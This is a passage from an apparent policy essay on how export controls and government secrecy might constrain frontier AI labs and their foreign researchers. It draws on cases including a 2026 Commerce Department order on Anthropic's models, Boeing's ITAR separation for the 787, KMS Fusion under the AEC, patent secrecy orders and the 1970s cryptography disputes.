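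A source told Gold that someone had proposed banning foreign nationals from working on these models in early discussions of Executive Order 14409, the June 2 order on testing frontier models, but that the idea never reached a draft. A person close to OpenAI told the Financial Times that the industry had been working to make sure foreign researchers could continue developing the most advanced models (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*). Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department sent a letter imposing such a ban on a single company.

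Fortune (2026) reported that the AI critic Gary Marcus thought the June 12 order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China. The order lasted 18 days, so it is a poor test of his prediction.

### Why firms restrict more than they have to

The June 12 letter didn't require Anthropic to cut off Americans in the United States, but continuing to serve them would have been enormously risky. Suppose Fable 5 had 100 million users and Anthropic had only asked them to declare their citizenship. If one in 1,000 was a foreign national who gave a false answer, Anthropic would have made 100,000 unlicensed exports.

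Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government can fine a company without proving intent. The maximum fine per violation is $300,000 (more after inflation adjustments) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For 100,000 violations, the maximum would be at least $30 billion. A regulator would be unlikely to seek that much, but lawyers with 90 minutes to decide wouldn't want to rely on that. A willful violation is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

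A lab with more time can still restrict too much. Suppose a lawyer sees a 1% chance that the export rules forbid a foreign researcher from using a certain model, and thinks a violation would cost the lab $10 million in fines, legal fees and lost business. Allowing access then has an expected cost of $100,000. If a month of the researcher's work on the model is worth $50,000 to the lab, the lawyer will advise against giving her access. But the researcher's work might have shown other labs how to fix a dangerous flaw they share, which could be worth $500,000 to everyone together. The lawyer leaves out that benefit because the lab would collect almost none of it.

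The lawyer is more likely to be cautious because everyone will know who approved the access if the government fines the lab. When a researcher can't use the model and a paper never gets written, nobody can say with any confidence what was lost, and the people the paper would have helped won't complain to the lawyer.

The same reasoning can justify secrecy. If a foreign employee might pass a model to a hostile intelligence service, the damage to the country could far exceed the $10 million the lab would pay, and in that case the lawyer would be allowing too much access. Whether a lab restricts too much depends on how likely a leak is and how much harm it would do, which the lab's legal bill doesn't measure.

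Companies can also learn caution from what happens to their competitors. The June 12 order did not cover OpenAI's models. In late June, according to Protect Democracy's complaint, OpenAI privately agreed with the government to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners. OpenAI described the limit as a short-term step toward a wider release. It may have agreed for its own security reasons, but it had also just seen that the Commerce Department could act against a company within 90 minutes.

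### SpaceX and General Motors

Export law lets green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum see controlled technology on the same terms as citizens. In two older cases, both from 2023, the Justice Department accused companies of creating obstacles for these groups and citing export rules as the reason.

The department sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in August of that year. It alleged that from 2018 to 2022 SpaceX had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and had refused to consider them fairly. The company had claimed in job advertisements and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. According to the complaint, only one of SpaceX's more than 10,000 hires in that period had identified himself as having asylum.

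SpaceX denied discriminating. Musk called the case political and said the company had been told repeatedly that hiring anyone without permanent residence would break arms-trafficking law. The company did have reason to be careful, because rockets fall under the State Department's arms-export rules, which are stricter than the Commerce Department's, and violating them can be a crime. SpaceX could also lawfully turn away most people on temporary work visas, because the ban on citizenship discrimination in hiring doesn't protect them. If the allegations were true, its mistake was to treat refugees and people with asylum like visa holders.

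SpaceX challenged the constitutional authority of the Justice Department's in-house judges, and a federal judge in Texas halted the case in November 2023. The department dropped it for good in February 2025, after the change of administration and while Musk was advising President Trump. No court decided whether the allegations were true, so the case can't prove that SpaceX broke the law. It does show that a company with years of experience with export rules publicly described them as stricter than they are.

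In the General Motors case, which the company settled in April 2023, the Justice Department found that GM had combined its check that new employees may work in the United States with its check of whether they need an export license. As a result, it required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start work. A company needs to know a visa holder's nationality to decide whether a license is necessary, but a permanent resident never needs one, so the passport served no purpose. A refugee who later received a green card might not have had a valid passport to show.

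GM paid $365,000, roughly the maximum civil fine for a single export violation at the time. That same week, the Commerce Department fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei. The cases aren't directly comparable, because Seagate had shipped millions of products abroad, which is much more serious than letting an engineer see a drawing. But a compliance officer who read about both would conclude that asking for too many passports is cheaper than missing an export. The statutes also cap the fine for a first case of citizenship discrimination at $2,000 per person, against $300,000 per export violation, before adjustments for inflation.

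The cases only partly support the argument about incentives. SpaceX's reported statements fit it well, since Musk himself cited the fear of prosecution. GM's demand for passports looks more like a badly designed form than a deliberate decision to avoid risk. Such a form can still stay in use for years at a large company, because the people it inconveniences are new employees who don't want to start by complaining.

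### Keeping the restriction narrow

A lab can prepare for an order like the one of June 12 by controlling access person by person. It would record which employees are foreign persons under the export rules, link that record to their accounts, and be ready to close one model to those people only. The GM settlement shows how to collect the information. The lab should ask for it separately from the documents that prove a right to work, and shouldn't demand a passport from someone whose nationality makes no legal difference.

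Checking customers is much harder. Dean Ball, a former White House official, predicted after the order that people would have to prove their citizenship to use Anthropic's models. Even that would not be enough for business customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that internal tools and autonomous agents also send requests to a model. Engineers of ten nationalities at an American bank might use Claude through the bank's own software and a single connection, and Anthropic would see only the bank.

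Lutnick's June 26 letter avoided this difficulty by approving organizations together with their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort them by citizenship. But someone had to choose the organizations, and Protect Democracy complained that neither the list nor the selection criteria were public. An independent safety researcher without a large employer would have had little chance of getting on the list.

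Licenses could protect research better if the government issued them together with the restriction. The Commerce Department came close to this in May 2019, when it issued a temporary general license days after restricting exports to Huawei. The license let companies continue some existing business with Huawei for 90 days, including reporting security flaws. A similar license on June 12 could have let Anthropic's foreign safety researchers continue testing Fable 5 under supervision. Instead, they waited two weeks for an exemption that covered only Mythos 5.

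A lab could also assign a controlled model to a separate team of citizens and permanent residents. This works well for a side project, but if the model is the lab's main product, many of the people who understand it best may be barred from working on it, and the remaining team will have fewer colleagues who can spot its mistakes.

Written guidance would be the least burdensome remedy. Mayer Brown suggested that the department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control based on them, so that every developer knows which models are affected. The department could also confirm in writing that permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum keep their access, and that researchers may still publish their findings. A lawyer who had guessed at a 1% risk could then rule it out. The guidance would also have to last. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of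 approved organizations "at any time", which gives a careful lab a reason to keep foreign researchers off its most sensitive projects even when no order is in force.

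## Boeing's separation of military and civilian technology

Boeing has built both airliners and military aircraft for decades. It made large carbon-fiber sections of the B-2 stealth bomber as a subcontractor to Northrop. It later designed the 787, which CompositesWorld described as the first full-size airliner with composite wings and fuselage. If Boeing had used technology developed for the bomber in the airliner, the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) might have required an arms-export license for every 787 it sold abroad. ITAR, which SpaceX cited in its hiring, also applies to unclassified technology.

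### One military chip in an airliner

In the 2000s, ITAR covered items on the US Munitions List, including technical data, that were designed, adapted or modified for military use, regardless of how the buyer intended to use them. The rules set no minimum size for a controlled part, so a commercial product that contained even a small one needed a license as a whole. Export lawyers call this the "see-through" rule because regulators look through the finished product to the parts inside.

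A license is little help to an airline. In its *First Written Submission of the United States* (2007) to the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which represents the US government in trade disputes, explained that each license covers a single transaction and names the country where the item may be used, while an airliner can fly almost anywhere. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2006) noted that ITAR also banned exports to several countries outright, including China, one of Boeing's largest markets.

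Boeing came into conflict with this rule over the QRS-11, a gyroscope chip an inch across that cost less than $2,000. The Maverick missile's guidance system used the chip, and in 1993 the State Department decided that it had "significant military utility" and needed an export license. Boeing's jets carried three of the chips in an instrument box, according to Arms Control Wonk's *BOING! State Department May Hit Boeing for 47 LARGE* (2005). Because the chips were controlled, the box and the $60 million jet carrying it also fell under military export rules.

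Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing exported 94 jets with the chip without a license, 19 of them to China. Dominic Gates reported in The Seattle Times' *Boeing pays $15 million fine* (2006) that the company kept exporting them after the State Department told it to stop, because its lawyers had said the department lacked jurisdiction. In the fall of 2003, two 737s could go to China only after President Bush signed a last-minute waiver.

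The government changed the rule for the QRS-11 chip in January 2004, two years before it settled with Boeing. The chip stayed on the military list when sold by itself, but counted as a commercial item once installed in a commercial jet's flight box. The Commerce Department took over control of the installed chips, according to Barnes Richardson's *Prudence a Necessity on Export Control Issues*. The see-through rule still applied to every other controlled part.

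Boeing still faced penalties for exports it made before the new rule. In 2005 the State Department drafted charges for 94 violations, which could have cost the company $47 million at $500,000 each. Boeing settled in March 2006 for $15 million, accepted an outside compliance officer for two years, and acknowledged that the department decides which technologies are defense items. Two suppliers, Goodrich and L-3, settled related charges for $7 million, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS-11 Penalties*. The department alleged that the suppliers had left important facts out of a request for a ruling on a product containing the chip.

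People disagreed about whether the exports did any harm. US officials told The Washington Times (2004) that China had obtained navigation technology used on advanced American missiles and warplanes. Boeing executives answered that an enemy who wanted the chip had easier ways to get it than buying a $60 million jet and taking apart the flight box. But Chinese airlines were buying the jets anyway and could have opened a box at little extra cost, which weakens that answer. Still, manufacturing the chips is much harder than obtaining a few of them, and the 2004 change suggests that the government considered the remaining risk acceptable.

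### How Boeing traced the technology in the 787

In February 2005, while the QRS-11 case was still open, Boeing began a systematic review of the technologies it had chosen for the 787. Its general counsel, Douglas Bain, told executives in January 2006 that export control was the "biggest issue we face".

The most detailed account of the review is in the US submission to the WTO, which is a work of advocacy. The European Communities had accused the United States of subsidizing Boeing's airliners through military research, so the American lawyers wanted to show that little of that research had reached the 787. They also described the QRS-11 exports as a mistake caused by "lack of clarity" about the chip's status, which is hard to reconcile with Gates's report that Boeing had ignored instructions to stop. Still, they cited numbered company procedures and attached the documents as exhibits, so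 their description of the process is probably reliable even where their conclusions are generous to Boeing.

Engineers filled in a structured questionnaire about any part or technical data that might have a military origin. Under Boeing's general procedure, each item's file had to include a full description, its development history, and evidence on whether anyone had ever designed or modified it for military use. If the documents clearly showed a commercial origin, the technology stayed on the aircraft. Boeing excluded anything with a military origin. When engineers couldn't establish an item's origin, the company either removed it or investigated further.

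Two items show how cautious the reviewers were. A surface layer that protects the aircraft from lightning was developed specifically for commercial use, but one of its main developers had a lot of military expertise, so Boeing asked the State Department to rule on it. The aluminum company Alcoa requested a similar ruling on the Eddie Bolt, a fastener that both civilian and military aircraft had used for years. The department found that neither item was controlled.

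The review also covered what engineers told each other. Phantom Works, Boeing's advanced research unit, did some work for the Pentagon. When its engineers toured the company to show their technologies to the airliner division, compliance staff monitored the presentations.

Boeing had a practical reason to control conversations and data as well as parts. The Los Angeles Times' *Japanese Helping 787 Take Wing* reported that more than 1,000 engineers from foreign suppliers worked alongside Boeing's own 787 designers. The Seattle Times' *Boeing shares work, but guards its secrets* (2007) described others in Japan, Italy and Russia working on a digital copy of the design that Boeing kept on servers near Seattle. If that design contained a military method, sharing the file with a foreign partner who opened it could have been an unlicensed export.

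### What the separation cost

No public total for the cost of the review has surfaced, nor has a list of the technologies that Boeing dropped or redesigned. But a false alarm in 2006 is known to have held up more than $500 million worth of aircraft. Dow Corning warned that some of its sealants might fall under ITAR, although airliners had used them for more than 30 years. Boeing stopped delivering jets for six days while the State Department considered the question. The department then ruled that the cured sealants weren't controlled.

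At an interest rate of 8%, tying up $500 million for six days costs about $660,000, a small sum for Boeing. But airlines that had planned routes around the new jets were angry, and nobody knew at the start that the halt would last only six days.

Separation also made military aircraft more expensive to build. The Navy's P-8A patrol plane is based on the 737, and Boeing could have saved money by building both on the same production line. But the P-8A needed so much extra work and so many controls on its electronic designs that the company set up a separate military line.

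Some suppliers had the opposite worry, that military use of a civilian part would bring it under ITAR. In a leaked US diplomatic cable, published in Scoop's *Airbus*, American suppliers described European companies that hesitated to use the same part number on civilian and military aircraft, fearing this would "contaminate" the part and disrupt commercial production. Under the rules of the time, military use alone didn't make a part a defense article, but modifying it for the military could. A company that kept two part numbers for identical parts was therefore restricting itself more than the law required, to avoid having to prove years later that nobody had modified the part.

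### Whether military research helped the 787 anyway

The American lawyers told the WTO that they had found 43 relevant Pentagon research contracts with Boeing, worth about $529 million, and that very little of the work could have applied to airliners. One contract began as a project on composites for a large transport plane, but the Air Force redirected it to fighter fuselages.

The WTO panel was only partly persuaded. According to USTR's summary of the ruling, it counted about $112 million of Pentagon research as a subsidy to Boeing that harmed Airbus. The research came from two programs, one on manufacturing technology and one on dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. NASA's research programs accounted for $2.6 billion. Third World Network, a policy research group, quoted the panel's finding that NASA and Pentagon support had caused Airbus to lose sales "through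 their effects on Boeing's development of technologies in relation to the 787". The EU later complained that the United States had not complied with the ruling. According to Hillman and Reynolds (2020), that complaint covered Pentagon contracts and the accelerated development of technology.

The panel's finding doesn't mean that Boeing's tracing failed, because export officials ask whether someone designed an item for the military, while a subsidy panel asks whether government money helped a company develop its technology. A carbon fiber curing method from a dual-use program could be free of export controls even if Boeing had it years earlier because the Pentagon paid for it. The review kept military items out of the 787, but it couldn't keep out everything the company had learned from military work, and the law didn't require it to.

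Boeing's controls have also failed since then. In February 2024 the company agreed to a $51 million settlement over 199 violations of the arms-export rules (Wedgeworth and Kyle, 2024, *DDTC Goes Back-To-Basics in Boeing Settlement*). Boeing had reported the violations itself, in 24 disclosures over about five years, according to the charging letter from DDTC, the State Department office that enforces ITAR. Despite two decades of practice and a strong reason to be careful, the company had misclassified some military items as commercial.

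### Commercial satellites after 1999

Satellite makers had a harder problem than Boeing, because in March 1999 the government began to treat their whole product as a military item. Chinese rockets carrying American satellites had failed in the mid-1990s, and US manufacturers had helped investigate. Officials concluded that the manufacturers had passed on knowledge that could improve China's missiles, and Congress responded by moving commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the Munitions List. One of the manufacturers was a Hughes division that Boeing later bought, and its violations led to a $32 million fine in 2003.

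The see-through rule then affected foreign satellites too. A European company needed US permission to export a satellite containing even one American sensor from the Munitions List. Some companies avoided this by buying parts elsewhere. USTR's submission cited a 2005 report about a European maker of satellite components that was giving up American parts because of ITAR. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, sold China a satellite advertised as "ITAR-free".

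Estimates of the damage to American companies differ widely. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, US space companies estimated that together they had lost roughly $590 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. Their compliance costs came to about $50 million a year. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, later put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $1.9 billion a year, more than three times the survey's figure for lost sales.

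It is also hard to tell how much of the loss the 1999 rule caused. American manufacturers' share of the world market fell steeply after the change, but the late 1990s had been unusually good for them because they were building dozens of satellites for Iridium and Globalstar, phone networks that both went bankrupt within a few years. European manufacturers were also improving, and a weak euro made their satellites cheaper. The market was small, too. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, two contracts that go to Europe instead of the United States change the market shares by ten percentage points. The survey is better evidence than market share because companies reported the sales they believed they had lost to the rule, but those companies also wanted the rule changed. European manufacturers' decisions to drop American parts make it likely that the American industry lost business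 because of the rule, but none of these figures establishes how much.

In 2012 the Pentagon and the State Department told Congress that most commercial communications satellites could leave the Munitions List without harming national security. A law of January 2013 let the president move them, and most returned to the Commerce Department's control in November 2014. Under the new rules, a foreign manufacturer can generally export a satellite without a US license if controlled American parts make up no more than 25% of its value. This allowance doesn't cover exports to countries under a US arms embargo, including China, so the see-through principle still applies to them.

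A related reform in October 2013 dealt with the suppliers' fear of contamination. Many parts are on the Munitions List only because of a general category for parts "specially designed" for military equipment. The reform redefined that term so that a part usually falls outside the category if a civilian product already uses an equivalent part. A bolt maker now has less reason to worry that selling to a bomber program will restrict its sales to airlines.

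### Tracing a training method

A frontier lab could copy part of Boeing's system by recording where each data set, piece of code and set of model weights came from, and replacing any that came from classified work. Training methods are harder to trace, because engineers can reuse what they learned on a military project without noticing. Boeing faced a mild version of this problem with its lightning protection, but it could send the State Department a physical product to judge, and no comparable office rules on where a training method came from. A lab would also lose more than Boeing did by leaving out anything with an unclear origin, since researchers pick up ideas from papers, colleagues and failed experiments and rarely record the source. Even so, Boeing has delivered more than 1,000 787s to airlines around the world, so a company can do military work and still sell a closely related civilian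 product globally if it accepts the expense and starts keeping records early. A lab that waits until an official asks will have to reconstruct from memory where its methods came from.

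## Private research placed under secrecy

KMS Industries, a private company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wanted to generate power by fusing hydrogen with lasers. Keith Brueckner, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, was developing an idea for the company that rivals suspected came from weapons secrets he had learned years before. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then ran the US nuclear weapons program, let the work go ahead only under its own security rules, although KMS was paying for it.

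### How the AEC took control of KMS's research

In laser fusion, a laser heats the surface of a tiny pellet that contains two heavy forms of hydrogen. The surface flies outward, and the recoil squeezes the hydrogen fuel inside. GAO, Congress's auditing office, explained in 1978 that this can compress the fuel to 100 times the density of a normal solid and make it hot enough for its atoms to fuse and release energy. A hydrogen bomb also compresses its fusion fuel, using X-rays from an atomic bomb, so a company that studied pellets could rediscover part of a weapon's design.

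Keith Brueckner already knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. He told the historian Alex Wellerstein that he had learned this in 1953 as a consultant at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, shortly after the first hydrogen bomb test (Wellerstein, 2008, *Interview of Keith Brueckner*). In 1968 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) sent him to a fusion conference in Novosibirsk, where other researchers were trying to heat fuel with lasers. He then got an AEC grant to study the subject, and his computer model of a pellet showed the fuel imploding. Brueckner was also a consultant to KMS, whose founder, Keeve Siegel, decided to invest in the idea, so private money paid for the work that followed the AEC-funded calculations.

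In 1969 AEC security officers told Brueckner his work was classified and he had to stop. Siegel wrote to AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg in November and again in January 1970, and Seaborg eventually let KMS continue.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) based its claim on the law of Restricted Data, which classifies nuclear secrets no matter who produces them. In a November 1970 note, the AEC stated that its classification rules bound all American citizens, not only those working for the government (Atomic Energy Commission, 1970). Its own lawyers had found this position hard to defend. Richard Hewlett, the AEC's historian, recounted this history in a study printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). From 1964 the AEC tried to write a regulation for "Private Restricted Data". In 1965 Wayne Barrett of the Justice Department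 replied that he doubted Congress had meant to give the agency such sweeping power. The New York City Bar Association called the draft unconstitutional in 1967. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the draft for more legal study, and they never issued the regulation.

When KMS came to the AEC later that year, the agency had a broad legal claim but no regulation for applying it, so it used a contract instead. By early 1971, judging from the documents Hewlett cites, it had gone back to "no-cost" contracts, under which the government paid a company nothing and the company accepted the AEC's rules on classification and security. The AEC's general counsel had advised against this in 1967, arguing that a government should issue orders rather than bargain with citizens over what they may say. But a company that signs such a contract is unlikely to challenge the agency's authority in court.

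Brueckner's papers suggested to Wellerstein that the terms also limited the project's staff to American citizens who had not worked on earlier military laser projects, although Brueckner didn't remember either condition. KMS set up a subsidiary, KMS Fusion, in 1971 and employed about 40 scientists.

Siegel could have gone to court and might well have won, but losing could have ended KMS's project and led to a criminal charge. A 1980 exchange about the *Progressive* case also fits KMS. A member of Congress asked Eric Fygi, an Energy Department lawyer, whether the threat of using the atomic secrecy law was more powerful than the law itself. Fygi answered, "That may very well be true in this case as in other cases."

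### What KMS could publish

KMS could announce results but not explain them fully. Brueckner assumed the company had obtained the AEC's permission for its public statements, and he said the details of its methods stayed classified. In May 1974 KMS claimed to have produced a fusion reaction with a laser. According to Time, the company called this a "definitive step" toward taming fusion. That year Brueckner and a colleague, Sieba Jorna, also published a long review article on laser fusion and the advantages of compression.

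By then the government's scientists had already published. In September 1972, John Nuckolls and colleagues at the Livermore weapons laboratory described laser compression in the journal *Nature*. Brueckner told Wellerstein that he had been upset because the article contained things he couldn't have put in his own papers, though he accepted it as a fact of life. The agency that decided what KMS could say also funded KMS's competitors, and it could declassify an idea when its own laboratories were ready to publish.

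KMS's work also put pressure on the government to relax its secrecy. Inverse credits Brueckner's patent applications with leading the government to declassify Nuckolls's early research. In May 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (1971) circulated a letter from the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, which ran Livermore, describing wide disagreement among its scientists. The letter raised the possibility that releasing much of the technology would serve the country better than hiding it, since openness would encourage at least as much work at home as abroad. Later that month the Atomic Energy Commission's *Final Report of the Laser Classification Panel* (1971) recommended "gradual declassification". The process was very slow. Brueckner filed a patent on fuel pellets in July 1970 and received it in October 1981. According to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser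 Fusion Program* (1994), significant parts of Livermore's experiments and models stayed classified until a decision of December 1993.

Secrecy did not ruin KMS Fusion. Brueckner's model predicted that about a kilojoule of laser energy would ignite a pellet, but the true figure was roughly a thousand times higher. He left in 1974, when it was clear that something was badly wrong with the theory. He said the AEC had been strict but fair and had delayed KMS by only a few months, though Wellerstein notes that letters from the time suggest a less friendly relationship. In 1976 and 1977 KMS Fusion, which had started out competing with the weapons laboratories, took research contracts from their sponsor, the government.

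### Whether the idea came from the bomb

James Tuck, a physicist at Los Alamos, accused Brueckner of stealing the laboratories' ideas. The laboratories had started earlier. In *Laser Fusion*, Ray Kidder of Livermore dates that laboratory's program to 1962, six years before the Novosibirsk conference. Brueckner had studied the design of the hydrogen bomb, and the most promising pellets resembled it. Wellerstein pressed him on how a computer program written to study heating could have revealed compression when nobody was looking for it. Brueckner eventually conceded that the accusation made some sense, because his knowledge of the bomb must have affected his early designs in some way.

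But both men agreed that influence is different from theft. Brueckner said that he had not known about the classified laser work at Livermore or Los Alamos when he ran his model. This kind of model calculates pressures from general physics, so a competent physicist who had never seen a weapon design could have used it to get the same implosion. The AEC's note of November 1970 lends this some support. In it, the agency described extensive work on laser fusion by foreigners and by American scientists outside its program, and warned that some workers seemed to be following the same paths as the weapons designers.

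Brueckner probably did not copy a design, but his time at Los Alamos probably helped him see what his results meant. Nobody, including Brueckner, can separate what he learned there from what he worked out himself after the fact.

Brueckner's case is a weaker legal precedent than it looks for the claim that secrecy extends to a cleared person's later ideas, though it is often the first example that comes to mind. The AEC claimed authority over the subject, whoever was working on it, so a physicist who had never held a clearance would have faced the same demand. Brueckner's past made people suspicious of him, but the AEC's legal argument didn't depend on it, and no court ruled on that argument.

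President Carter's 1978 order on classification barred officials from classifying the product of private research unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it or the product revealed classified information to which its developer had been "given prior access". An inventor with a clearance could therefore lose a protection that an inventor without one kept, but only if the invention revealed classified information he had been given. The current order, from 2009, has no such provision. Under it, a cleared researcher's new idea about her lab's own model is secret only if it restates classified information, which can be hard to judge.

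The Atomic Energy Commission had worried about the later work of people with security clearances since at least 1963, when its staff noticed that many of the engineers building commercial devices useful for making nuclear material had worked on classified projects. The staff feared that declassifying the devices would encourage more people to take their ideas to industry. The Federation of American Scientists, writing about Wellerstein's book, noted that the government had last classified privately generated nuclear information in 2001.

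### Secrecy orders on patents

Outside the nuclear field, the government can use the patent system to order a private inventor to keep an invention secret. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers even inventions the government neither funded nor owns, but only if someone has filed a patent application for them. It therefore doesn't apply to a training method that a lab keeps as a trade secret or publishes without seeking a patent.

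If the government has a property interest in an invention, the agency with that interest may request a secrecy order. Otherwise, the patent office shows the application to the defense agencies that might want an order. An agency head's opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security" is enough to require the patent office to issue one. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that the defense agencies had delegated this judgment to officials far below the agency heads. The patent office could do little except point out that someone had already published the invention.

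A secrecy order stops the patent from issuing and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Violating it carries a penalty of up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. An inventor may appeal. According to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*, an order lasts a year, and the government may renew it for a year at a time. But orders issued during the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950 could stay in force without this yearly review until six months after the emergency ended. That period ended in March 1979.

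An inventor may ask the responsible agency to pay for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The House committee called this right "more illusory than real". Since 1945 inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department, about one for every thousand orders. The department had settled eight and denied ten, and Congress had dealt with one in a private bill. Defense agencies argued that an inventor whose only possible customer was the government lost nothing if the government chose not to buy. An inventor who planned to sell to civilian customers has a better claim but must prove how much the product would have earned had it been sold.

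A secrecy order can stay in force after the information it protects has been declassified. In November 1963 the patent office imposed one on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles made by Conductron, a company that Siegel had founded before KMS. The Air Force declassified the tiles in September 1970, partly because it had tons of classified scrap and no cheap way to destroy it. Conductron had already pointed out civilian uses, such as rooms for testing antennas. The order stayed in force until February 1975.

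The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's figures. "John Doe" orders are secrecy orders imposed on private inventors when the government has no property interest in their work.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New "John Doe" orders | Orders in effect at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
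| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

Over these five years, about one in nine new orders was imposed on a private inventor. A speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* reported 18 such orders for fiscal 2025 and a total of 6,543 orders in effect, figures that are plausible but second-hand. Most orders cover government-sponsored inventions, where secrecy "amounts to the government silencing itself", according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). Orders on private inventors are the most open to challenge as censorship before publication, but the Federation of American Scientists (2013) knew of no such challenge.

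### What secrecy did to inventors in the Second World War

The best measurement of the harm done by such orders comes from World War II, when the patent office made roughly one application in 25 secret. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022), an economist at Duke University, used government archives to identify 8,475 of the roughly 11,200 applications under secrecy orders. They covered radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber, among other technologies. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war. He compared the secret applications with about 19,000 that officials had reviewed and decided not to make secret.

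Gross first asked whether companies went on patenting in a field where they had received secrecy orders. Let s be the share of a company's wartime applications in a field that the government made secret. He estimated how the chance that the company patented there again depended on s, compared with its record in the early 1930s:

change in probability = β × s

From 1946 to 1950, a company with half its applications under secrecy orders was about 13.5 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than it would have been with none (β ≈ −0.27). The effect lasted through 1960. It was stronger for companies without a wartime research contract (β = −0.40), and Gross found no clear effect for those with one. The effect was larger for small companies than for large ones.

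To study how the length of secrecy affected later inventions, Gross used the fact that the patent office lifted nearly all the orders at once, on November 30, 1945. An invention from 1940 had therefore usually been secret for years, and one from 1945 for months. He compared secret patents with others from the same field and year. Among companies without research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap appeared mostly in citations from patents filed three or four years afterward. He concludes that long secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

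His evidence on sales comes from one company, the chemical maker Du Pont. He searched Du Pont's catalogs for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in wartime patent titles. The catalogs listed about 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never reviewed. The 1944 and 1946 catalogs listed almost none of the terms from secret patents, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

The orders also kept the inventions secret, as officials wanted. Gross writes in a summary of the study that words from secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", spread suddenly through books and other patents once the orders ended.

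These estimates have limits. Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, so secret and ordinary patents differed from the start, although Gross's comparison of inventions kept secret for longer and shorter periods reduces that problem. The patent office began printing citations only in 1947, so the earliest follow-on work doesn't appear in them. A company that stopped patenting may have kept inventing without disclosing the results. Gross could not tell whether the country invented less overall, because the fields with the most secrecy were growing quickly anyway.

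Applying the results to a frontier lab takes further care, because a wartime order took away the inventor's patent and often the chance to sell the product, while a lab that withholds a paper can still sell the model it describes. The finding about citations applies best to labs, since it concerns what other people could build on. The companies for which Gross found no clear harm were those with a government contract, which is a reason to doubt that labs would resist secrecy.

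### George Davida and the cryptographers

In the late 1970s the US government tried to restrict civilian research on codes, and mostly failed. Until then the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had done nearly all the research in the field. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that would let strangers communicate secretly without first exchanging a secret key, and other university researchers soon published more methods.

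The first warning came in July 1977, when Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the engineers' society IEEE that its cryptography conferences might break the arms-export rules. The NSA said he had written on his own initiative. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had offered to mail a paper on their new encryption method to anyone who asked. Although no official had ordered them to wait, they held the copies back for months while lawyers considered the export rules, then sent them out.

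In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. Davida could no longer lawfully discuss his invention with colleagues. That month the office also imposed an order on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai of Seattle had developed with three partners. The chancellor of Davida's university protested publicly, and newspapers covered the story. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October.

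The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. In February 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that authors voluntarily send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that restraints would damage the research and that the NSA had not shown a need for them. Some authors submitted their papers, and others published without sending them. In January 1982 Inman, by then at the CIA, warned scientists that if they refused voluntary review in other sensitive fields, public anger over lost technology could lead to harsher laws. Congress never gave the NSA a general power to approve cryptography papers.

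Secrecy held in laser fusion partly because the law was stronger there than in cryptography. The Atomic Energy Act covered the information itself, in any form, while a patent secrecy order bound only someone who had applied for a patent, and it was doubtful whether the export rules could be applied to a scientific paper. Laser fusion work was also easier to control. KMS needed powerful lasers, millions of dollars and tritium, a fuel that the AEC regulated, while a cryptographer needed mathematics and a computer. The career of KMS's leading scientist also depended on clearances. By the time Davida's order arrived, the central ideas in cryptography were in print, and banks and other businesses wanted to use them.

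Siegel and Brueckner wanted permission to continue, so they accepted the AEC's terms and kept their disagreements mostly private, while Davida had the support of a university willing to embarrass the government. A safety researcher at a frontier lab can often take her ideas elsewhere as easily as a cryptographer can, but she needs the company's models and computers to test them. If the company prefers to keep its government customer happy, she has no equivalent of Davida's chancellor to protest for her.

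## Publication clauses in university defense contracts

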